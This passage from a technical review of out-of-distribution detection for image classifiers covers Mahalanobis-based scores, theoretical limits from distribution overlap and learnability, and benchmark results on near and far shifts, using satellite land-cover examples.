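$$\text{MD}(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the class mean along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. In one test, the network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the new classes came from CIFAR-10. The new images lay clearly farther from the class mean than normal images did in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions the two were about equally far away, but those directions still made up a large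 part of the total.

Suppose a detector adds up 500 directions, each contributing about 1 to the score of a normal image. Normal scores then average 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. If a new class adds a total of 20 across just ten of those directions, it scores about 520, which is within the normal range. If the detector used only those ten directions, normal images would average 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the new class would score about 30, well above the normal range.

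Nobody knows in advance which directions a new class will affect. Ren and colleagues therefore fit a second bell-shaped distribution to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z), \qquad s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k \text{RMD}_k(z)$$

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an input's distance to the whole training set from its distance to the nearest class. The two terms cancel in directions that don't separate the classes, because each class has nearly the same mean and spread there as the whole set. The difference remains in directions that do separate them, where the whole set is much more spread out than any one class. This raised the AUROC on the CIFAR-100 test from 0.75 to 0.81.

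The subtraction removes useful signals along with the noise. In the earlier example, cropland has a greenness of 0.6, forest has a greenness of 0.9, and both have a brightness of 0.5. We assume equal numbers of each class and standard deviations within a class of 0.05 for greenness and 0.1 for brightness.

| Input | Greenness, brightness | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cropland | 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
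| Orchard | 0.75, 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Artificial turf | 0.6, 0.9 | 16 | −0.9 |

The relative distance still flags the orchard, which lies between the two known classes. But it gives turf the same score as cropland, because turf is unusual only in brightness and the subtraction cancels differences in brightness. It would also cancel a covariate shift that brightens every image. The method suits new classes that differ from the known ones in the same ways the known ones differ from each other.

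The gain also depends on the network. On the CIFAR-100 test, the plain softmax score already reached 0.80. A vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection reached 0.67 with the ordinary distance and 0.80 with the relative distance. After Ren and colleagues trained it further on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance reached 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93. They suspect that the extra training removed most of the directions that carry no information about class.

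### The limit set by overlap

Even an ideal detector makes mistakes if normal and shifted inputs can look the same. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of normal inputs and $q(x)$ that of shifted ones, and suppose that both kinds arrive in equal numbers. The best policy for any $x$ is to choose the kind with the higher density, and the policy is wrong whenever the other kind turns up. Adding up these unavoidable mistakes gives

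$$\text{least error} = \frac{1}{2}\int \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)\,dx = \frac{1 - \text{TV}}{2}, \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The step from the integral to TV uses the identity $\min(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - |a - b|)$. Gabetni and colleagues apply this standard result to covariate shift.

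Suppose each input is a single number, and unshifted and shifted inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means $\delta$ apart. Then $\text{TV} = 2\Phi(\delta/2) - 1$ and the best possible AUROC is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

| Distance between means | TV | Least error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 46% | 0.56 |
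| 3 | 0.87 | 7% | 0.98 |

At a distance of 0.2, the best possible detector is wrong 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. More training data or a better network would not help, because the number contains almost no information about which distribution it came from.

A shift that is near by total variation (TV) distance is therefore hard to detect in single inputs by definition, but a shift that is near by data source or class meaning need not be. Gabetni and colleagues assume that TV is close to 0 under covariate shift, but evidence from the previous section contradicts this for some of their own test sets. Long and colleagues' probe, trained on network features, separated corrupted photographs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.987. Since an AUROC cannot exceed $1 - (1 - \text{TV})^2/2$, the TV in that case must be at least about 0.84.

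### Averaging over a batch

A difference too small to see in one input can be obvious in the average of many. For the bell curves whose means are 0.2 apart, the average of 400 inputs has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so the difference is four standard errors. With the threshold halfway between the two means, the detector misjudges 2.3% of batches from either curve, compared with 46% of single inputs. The AUROC for whole batches is 0.998.

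This calculation assumes that the 400 inputs are independent, which satellite images often are not. If an operator cuts one scene into 400 small images, they share the same haze, sun angle and soil moisture. When any two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If the $n = 400$ inputs in a batch have a correlation of only 0.05 with each other, the standard error is 0.23, compared with 0.05 for independent inputs. The difference of 0.2 is then less than one standard error, and the batch gives an estimate only as precise as one from about 19 independent inputs.

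The example also needs the whole batch to be shifted. If only 40 of the 400 inputs come from the shifted distribution, the average moves by 0.02, or 0.4 standard errors. And a batch alarm tells the operator that something about the data has changed without identifying the images responsible. It suits a gradual change of season or sensor better than a single unfamiliar object. (How to monitor batches in practice is a matter for the section on operators.)

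### When detection cannot be learned

The overlap limit applies even to someone who knows both distributions exactly. In practice, a detector's designer has examples only of normal inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when such examples are enough.

Their definition starts with a set of situations that might arise, each consisting of a normal distribution and a shifted one, and a set of detectors to choose from. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is shifted, the risk of a detector $h$ is

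$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its average loss on normal inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its average loss on shifted ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given only normal examples, comes as close as we like to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. It must do so in every situation in the set, at a rate that holds for all of them.

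This definition requires the algorithm only to match the best available detector, which also makes mistakes when the distributions overlap, so overlap alone does not count as a failure. But overlap makes the best detector depend on $\alpha$, and normal examples provide no information about $\alpha$. For the bell curves whose means are 3 apart, the best threshold is 1.5 when half the inputs are shifted. It rises to 2.2 when only a tenth are shifted, because false alarms then account for more of the total error. A detector that keeps the threshold at 1.5 then has an error rate of 6.7%, twice the achievable 3.4%, and no number of normal examples would correct the threshold.

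Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for every $\alpha$ if detection is to be learnable:

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Detection is learnable only if a single detector can get, or very nearly get, both the best result on normal inputs and the best result on shifted inputs. Suppose one available detector makes no mistakes on normal inputs and another makes none on shifted inputs. When there is only one normal class, a detector that passes every input and one that flags every input fit this description. If the normal and shifted distributions overlap, no single detector achieves both results, so the condition fails and detection is not learnable.

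Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that using the AUROC does not avoid the problem, even though the AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$. The best ranking also depends on which shift occurs. If the mean moves up by 0.2, the best score treats high values as unusual and has an AUROC of 0.56. If the mean moves down by 0.2, the same score has an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

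The 2022 paper also proves that detection can be unlearnable even when normal and shifted inputs never overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detectors have limited flexibility. For the fully connected neural networks it considers, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel takes a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee is of little practical use.

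Fang and colleagues report a more encouraging result for far shifts, which they define as those in which every shifted input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every possible normal input. If the inputs also lie in a closed and bounded region, detection is learnable with suitable detectors, including a nearest-neighbour detector. For near shifts they say only that detection "may be not learnable", since some near cases involve overlap, and they leave the general question open.

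In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to another. Even then, ruling out overlap between normal and OOD examples was not enough to make detection learnable. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limiting the detectors' flexibility would make detection learnable whenever a perfect detector is available. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A learner cannot tell from normal examples which number to exclude.

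If there is a gap $\tau$, however, their method accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example and flags it otherwise. This never misses a shifted input, and false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. It amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. They found that some near shifts are learnable too, provided the distributions do not overlap and at least one has a smoothly changing density. Smoothness keeps most of the probability away from the boundary between normal and shifted inputs, which has much the same effect as a gap.

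All these positive results assume that normal and shifted inputs never overlap, so they do not apply to bell curves 0.2 apart. The negative results concern guarantees against every situation in a set, so a detector without such a guarantee may still catch the shifts that a particular satellite meets. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst cases lack.

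### Information that the classifier discards

A detector can miss a shift because the images themselves overlap, or because the classifier discards whatever made the shifted images distinctive, as with the artificial turf. The turf's brightness is four standard deviations from that of cropland, which gives a TV of 0.95 and a lowest possible error of about 2%. On greenness alone, the TV is 0 and the lowest possible error is 50%.

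Processing data can reduce the total variation distance between two distributions but never increase it, so no score computed from the features can recover a difference that is missing from them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced this effect with real photographs. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. People can easily tell most cats from dogs, so the network had discarded a difference that is present in the photographs.

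The two causes have different remedies. If the features don't preserve the difference, another network or an earlier layer may still contain it. If the images themselves are too similar, the operator needs more information about each place, such as another spectral band, a sharper image or a second date. At a resolution of 10 metres, for example, a young orchard and a shrubby pasture might give nearly identical pixels, and no network could then use a single image to tell them apart.

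### Do these detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues call detecting shifts with a classifier trained only on normal data "fundamentally flawed", whatever scoring formula is used, and they see no easy fix. In their view, distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and output scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to give, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

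Their evidence against distance scores comes from four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network and each set of new classes, they trained a linear classifier on the features of images labelled as normal or new, much like the probe that Long and colleagues used. They treat this "oracle" as the best any feature-based method could do. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups, which suggests that the networks' features had lost some of the information that distinguishes them.

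Much of the remaining error came from directions in feature space that were irrelevant to the shift. When Li and colleagues used the shifted images to select 32 to 256 useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The best directions depended on the test set. The 32 that worked best for new object classes made the detector worse on textures and nature photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions. It helped the older convolutional networks but brought little or no improvement on the vision transformers.

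Output scores led to both false alarms and missed detections. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so the model's output is rightly uncertain. Because of this uncertainty, the scores separated these normal images from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model often gave confident labels to striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, and the detectors performed at about chance on them. Softmax thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of new ones, on average across 14 models and three sets of new images.

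Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies as well:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by over 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in it. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" caught bottles and cans but not hamsters, which were closer to one of its known classes, porcupines.
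- Measuring uncertainty about the model's own parameters became less useful as the training set grew. With more data the parameters become more certain, but new classes are no less likely to turn up.
- A larger network trained on internet-scale data, DINOv2, kept more useful features. Even so, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest set was still more than 5 points short of perfect.

Modelling the normal data more accurately does not necessarily help either. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and shifted inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is almost certainly normal here. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores higher values as more unusual and reaches 0.92.

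That example also reveals a difficulty with what the paper recommends instead. It wants detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and the top half is unknown unless someone knows what the shift will look like. If the shifted inputs were centred on −2 instead of 2, the "better" model would have an AUROC of 0.08, while the accurate one would still have 0.86. For an operator who does not know which way the data will move, the accurate model is the safer choice. The recommended question may be the right one, but normal data alone cannot answer it, which is close to what the learnability theorems say.

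### How far the methods can be defended

"Irreducible" is arguably too strong a word for the errors the oracle leaves. The oracle is a linear classifier on one layer, and a more flexible detector might separate the same features better. Other layers may also contain information that the last one lacks, which is why Gabetni and colleagues use features from the middle of the network to detect covariate shifts. The oracle's errors show what is hard to recover from the usual features with a linear rule, but other methods that use the network might still recover it.

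Some failures of the Mahalanobis distance also have a cheaper explanation. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, link its uneven results to feature vectors that vary greatly in length, which breaks the assumption of bell-shaped classes with a shared spread. They rescale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert_2}$$

Across 44 models, this rescaling consistently improved the Mahalanobis methods. Part of the poor performance that Li and colleagues report may therefore come from a bad fit rather than from measuring the wrong thing. But rescaling cannot restore a difference that the network has discarded, so it would not help in the example of the cats and dogs.

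Hendrycks and Gimpel designed the softmax score to catch misclassified images as well as images from a different distribution, and it separated correct from incorrect CIFAR-10 predictions with an AUROC of 0.93. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels may therefore be glad when it flags a normal photograph that could have several labels. However, the score can still miss confident mistakes. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, the network labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so the score could detect neither the new class nor the errors.

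Training on more varied data is the most promising response. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection, because a network that has to separate more classes keeps more features. They compared 54 models and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually better at detecting new classes. But some of the best results came from models first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "new" test classes were taken. Only the final classifier had not been trained on those classes, so the scores probably overstate how well these models would detect classes that the whole network had never seen.

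The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: these scores are imperfect substitutes for the quantity an operator wants, and they work when a shift happens to change the features or logits that the classifier uses. They are least reliable when the classifier has few classes and the new class shares the features that separate them. Land-cover classifiers can easily be in that position, since one trained from scratch on EuroSAT learns to separate only ten classes.

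## Are new classes harder to detect when they resemble known ones?

New classes are usually harder to detect when they resemble the known ones, even if all the pictures come from the same source, but the size of the effect varies widely between detectors and networks. Some detectors even do better on new classes that closely resemble the known ones than on photographs of house numbers.

### Near and far sets in OpenOOD v1.5

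The usual test is *OpenOOD v1.5*, for which Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods on the same images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and the far sets are MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes). The sets for a CIFAR-100 classifier are the same, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100. For an ImageNet classifier, the near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

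Some of these collections contained known classes, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also gave each near group a set from the same source as the training images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from a collection called Tiny Images. Their pictures differ little in style, so a detector has to tell them apart by content.

The table gives the AUROC on the near and far sets for six post-hoc detectors.

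| Detector | CIFAR-10 (near / far) | CIFAR-100 (near / far) | ImageNet (near / far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.90 |
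| ASH | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.96 |

No detector scores best on every dataset. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the energy, has the best ImageNet scores in the table and the worst CIFAR-10 scores. The nearest-neighbour detector has the best CIFAR-10 scores but scores below most of the others on the ImageNet near sets.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all six detectors do worse on the near sets. For ImageNet, this is partly because the sets were sorted by difficulty. On CIFAR-100, the softmax and energy scores do slightly better on the near sets than on the far ones. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues found the same with a different network in *COOkeD* (2025), where the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.83 against CIFAR-10 (near) and 0.81 against house numbers (far).

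*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared activations layer by layer in a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. The other six classes produced normal activations in the early layers and unusual ones only later. Images of house numbers produced very unusual activations in the early layers but more normal ones later. This suggests that a detector that uses only the network's outputs can miss images whose early activations were clearly unusual.

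### Detectors trained on examples of new classes

Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers, had the best AUROC on the CIFAR-100 near sets of all the methods Zhang and colleagues compared, at 0.88. On the far sets it reached only 0.81. They explain that the training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the near sets. The test images' closeness to the outliers mattered more than their closeness to the known classes.

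*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports a similar limit. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, outlier exposure averaged about 0.99 across six sets of new images. On a collection of bird photographs, with pictures of places as the outliers, it did worse than ordinary training. Its performance worsened as the test images lay farther from the outliers in feature space.

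In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of the gain from such examples carries over to new data. They first ran the usual check, fitting detectors to half of a set of new images and testing them on the other half. Then they fitted the same detectors to the other sets in the benchmark and tested them on the set left out. A detector that has learned to recognise novelty in general should perform similarly on both tests.

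| Detector | ImageNet: same set | ImageNet: set left out | CIFAR-100: same set | CIFAR-100: set left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based score with no fitting to new images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Linear detector fitted to the features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the gain from fitting disappeared when the test set was new to the detector. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets.

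The linear probe described earlier, which separated SSB-hard from ImageNet so well, was trained on labelled SSB-hard images, so it could have relied partly on features peculiar to that collection. The room for improvement on SSB-hard may therefore be smaller than the probe's score implies.

### The remaining gap on ImageNet

Large pre-trained networks were already good at detecting new classes in small photographs in 2021. After further training on CIFAR-100, the vision transformer from the previous section detected the classes of CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.94. In the same year, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Fort and colleagues, tested CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. They gave CLIP the names of both the known and the new classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe the results as strong but note that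 an operator would not normally have the names of the new classes.

Later CLIP methods do without them. NegLabel compares each image with the known class names and with a list of words chosen to be unlike them, and flags images that match the second list too well. COOkeD, the method of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, combines three classifiers: an ordinary one, CLIP using class names alone (known as zero-shot CLIP), and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. It averages their probabilities for each class $k$ and uses the entropy of the result as the detection score:

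$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{3}\left(p_k^{\text{ordinary}}(x) + p_k^{\text{zero-shot}}(x) + p_k^{\text{linear}}(x)\right), \qquad s(x) = -\sum_k \bar p_k(x)\log \bar p_k(x)$$

The score rises when each classifier is unsure, or when each is confident but they disagree. The second case is useful because one classifier's confident mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

In *OODD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the detector learn from the inputs it receives in use. The detector stores the features of the most unusual inputs so far and raises the score of later inputs that resemble them. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal called PLUS to existing detectors. PLUS worked best with GEN, a score computed from the classifier's outputs.

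| Method (known classes: ImageNet) | Near | Far | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.76 | 0.85 | 9 |
| SCALE, an activation-based score | 0.81 | 0.97 | 15 |
| OODD | 0.73 | 0.94 | 21 |
| NegLabel, with a large CLIP model | 0.78 | 0.95 | 17 |
| COOkeD, with a large CLIP model | 0.82 | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| GEN with PLUS | 0.85 | 0.92 | 7 |

The difference between near and far scores is a poor measure of progress by itself. The old softmax score has one of the smallest differences because it does badly on both groups, and GEN with PLUS has a small difference partly because its far score is lower than those of the other recent methods. The shortfall from a perfect AUROC is more informative. Between the softmax score and the best result in each column, this shortfall fell by less than 40% on the near sets, from 0.24 to 0.15, and by over three quarters on the far sets, from 0.15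 to 0.03.

Much of the improvement on the near sets came from better networks. GEN scored 0.77 with the older ResNet-50 and 0.83 with the network used in *Don't Replace, Complement*, and PLUS added another two points. With the same change of network, the energy score's result fell to 0.65 on the near sets and 0.53 on the far ones. This combination of detector and network therefore did worse on the far sets, which Zhang and colleagues had classed as easy.

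CombOOD is an exception to this pattern, scoring 0.95 on the near sets and 0.90 on the far ones in the *OpenOOD* leaderboard, as reproduced by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. No other method they list comes within 13 points of it on the near sets. Its near-set score matches the average of the linear probes trained on labelled images from those sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could not include CombOOD in their wider tests because of implementation problems, so it is unclear how well the result would hold elsewhere.

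OODD illustrates why near sets tend to improve more slowly. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection from 0.82 to 0.94 on the far sets, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 on the near ones. Yang and colleagues note that the scores of near classes overlap considerably with those of normal images. The examples OODD stores are therefore likely to include normal images, which makes them less useful for comparison. However, the near sets gained more than the far ones when the known classes were a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

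### Has the model already seen the "new" classes?

A network may have trained on the classes that a benchmark treats as new. This problem is especially likely with SSB-hard because all its classes come from ImageNet-21K. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested eight ImageNet classifiers, five of which had previously trained on ImageNet-21K labels.

It is hard to know which classes are new to CLIP, because it was trained on captioned pictures from the web. Long and colleagues assume that CLIP was exposed to all the images in their benchmark. This helps them because they use CLIP to measure how far each image is from the known classes. But if CLIP were being tested as a detector, the same assumption would mean that none of the classes were truly unfamiliar to it.

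How much this matters depends on which new classes the operator expects. If they are likely to be ordinary objects, a network that already has features for them is useful. But its score is weak evidence of how well it will detect objects that were rare or absent in the pre-training data.

Despite its general training, zero-shot CLIP was worse than an ordinary classifier at detecting new classes in satellite images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues split the 38 land-use types in PatternNet, a satellite image collection, into 19 known types and 19 new ones. Zero-shot CLIP labelled only 70% of the known images correctly and detected the new types with an AUROC of 0.73. An ordinary classifier trained on the known types reached an AUROC of 0.95, and a linear classifier on CLIP's features reached 0.96. CLIP's features were evidently good enough to separate the land-use types, so the weakness was probably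 in matching satellite images to class names.

The ordinary classifier's result is also encouraging for operators whose models have few classes, because the classifier had only 19. However, its training started from a network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so it may have kept features that a network trained from scratch on 19 classes would not have learned.

In the satellite-image tests, NegLabel raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.98 on the far sets but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.66 on the new land-use types, compared with a plain softmax score on the same mid-sized CLIP model. NegLabel relies on words chosen for being unlike the known classes, and these may help little when a new class resembles a known one.

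Pre-training also leaves most errors uncorrected on a particularly hard set of photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues built the set from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 2,597 of which an earlier relabelling project had left without a class. Annotators examined these using image searches and machine-written descriptions, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

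These images went through the same collection process as the normal ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences between sources. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the best detector on a ResNet-50 missed 80% of the new ones. DINOv3, a network with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images, gave the best result of the eight classifiers but still missed 64%. In an earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network in the same family, also beat an ordinary network of the same size on both near and far sets.

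However, the 655 images are an extreme case. They are in the set because people once mistook them for known classes. ImageNet's training labels probably contain similar mistakes, so the classifiers may have learned to give some of these objects the wrong label. New classes that an operator encounters by chance should be easier to detect on average.

### Does resemblance itself cause the difficulty?

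Testing this requires varying how closely new classes resemble known ones without also changing the style of the pictures. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* does so with datasets in which the known and new classes are the same kind of thing, such as birds. It divides the new bird species into an easy and a hard group according to how many visual attributes they share with the known species, and it uses similar groups for cars, aircraft and ImageNet. The detection score is the largest logit of a ResNet-50.

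| Images | Easy group (less similar) | Hard group (more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Birds | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Cars | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Aircraft | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The hard groups score 5 to 12 points lower. A difference in style is unlikely to explain this, because new birds are photographed in much the same way whether or not they resemble known ones.

The effect of nearly 40 points that Long and colleagues found is much larger because their new classes cover a wider range. At one end are subspecies of known animals and at the other are unrelated objects such as gaskets. They summarise the effect as the slope of a straight line through the results. If $a_i$ is the AUROC at level $i$ of $n$ levels, and $\bar a$ is the average, the slope is

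$$b = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)\left(i-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(i-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2}$$

The table gives the slopes for changes in class and in appearance. A positive slope means that a larger shift makes the new classes easier to detect. For example, a slope of 5.6 points per step for the softmax score amounts to about 39 points over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest.

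| Detector | ImageNet-21K: class | ImageNet-21K: appearance | Generated images: class | Generated images: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Softmax | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

These results depend on how well CLIP's features separate class from appearance. Long and colleagues checked this by classifying ImageNet pictures with each half of the features. Accuracy was 67% with the half meant to represent class and 7% with the half meant to represent appearance, compared with 70% for the full set. The separation is imperfect but good enough to compare the two effects.

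In real collections, images that are farther in meaning from the known classes also tend to differ more in appearance, which complicates the comparison. Only 63 of the roughly one million ImageNet-21K images closest in meaning to the known classes fall into the three highest levels of appearance change, compared with a third of those farthest in meaning. This link is unlikely to explain why classes farther in meaning were easier to detect, because larger changes in appearance made detection slightly harder in ImageNet-21K.

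The generated images avoid the problem because there are 5,000 pictures at every combination of levels. The class effect remains but is only about half as large for nearest neighbours and the softmax score. Long and colleagues suggest that detectors respond to traces left by the image generator, which makes even closely related classes easier to detect. GradNorm hardly responded to class differences in real photographs but responded more strongly than the softmax score in the generated images, so its apparent insensitivity to class depended on the test images.

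Incorrect labels may also account for part of the 40-point effect. At the lowest level, some of the "new" images show a known class under another name, such as the African bush elephants mentioned earlier. A detector should not flag these images, but its AUROC falls when it treats them as normal. The bird, car and aircraft results are probably less affected, because each of those collections splits a single list of classes into known and new ones.

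Researchers can also test the effect of resemblance with zero-shot CLIP, because changing its list of known classes does not alter the network. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues computed a large CLIP model's plain softmax score on the same new images, once with 200 known ImageNet classes and once with all 1,000. Adding 800 classes lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.73 on the near sets and from 0.97 to 0.91 on the far ones. With the longer list, more of the new images closely resembled a known class. The longer list also makes the correct label less certain for normal images, which may explain part of both drops.

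Training an ordinary classifier on more classes should help it notice unfamiliar objects, because it learns more distinctions, but it also means there are more known classes that a new one can resemble. The second effect seems to be stronger in *OpenOOD v1.5*, where the softmax score reached 0.83 on the near sets with 200 known classes but only 0.76 with 1,000, even though the larger task used a larger network.

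## Can detectors tell a change of appearance, and should they flag it?

Detectors built on an ordinary classifier can identify a drastic change of appearance, such as a painting in place of a photograph, but do little better than chance on slight changes. Detectors trained on examples of the change identify both kinds, so even a slight change leaves traces in the images. It is less clear whether detectors should flag these changes, because a classifier may still label a changed image correctly.

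### Post-hoc detectors on altered versions of ImageNet

Gabetni and colleagues tested 14 post-hoc detectors on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The task was to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from the four altered sets whose feature distances appeared earlier. All four sets show classes the model was trained on, so detectors can distinguish them only by appearance. ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) and GenImage (generated pictures) are near ImageNet in feature distance, while ImageNet-R (renditions such as paintings and sketches) and ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) are far from it.

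The table gives the AUROC for eight of the methods. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie from the directions in which training features vary most.

| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
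| ReAct | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| GEN | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ViM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

None of the 14 methods scored above 0.59 on ImageNet-V2 or 0.61 on GenImage. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of ImageNet-V2, every method also flagged at least 92% of the ordinary photographs. The best of Long and colleagues' ten detectors also scored 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, so the failure is not limited to one set-up.

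The number 14 slightly overstates the variety of detectors. On both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, the energy score, ASH and SCALE have the same results as one another, to the last printed digit on all three measures. ASH and SCALE are supposed to reshape the activations before computing the energy, so the reshaping apparently had no effect in those two tests.

ImageNet-C does not fit the rule that farther shifts are easier to detect. In the middle layer of the network, it is farther from ImageNet than ImageNet-R is, yet the three best methods on ImageNet-R each score about 11 points lower on ImageNet-C. This may be because these methods normally use features from the end of the network, where most of ImageNet-C is closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-R is.

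Anomaly detectors, which model normal images without reference to their classes, did better on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-R. PaDiM, for example, scored 0.86 on ImageNet-C and 0.62 on ImageNet-R. It scored 0.50 on ImageNet-V2, no better than the others.

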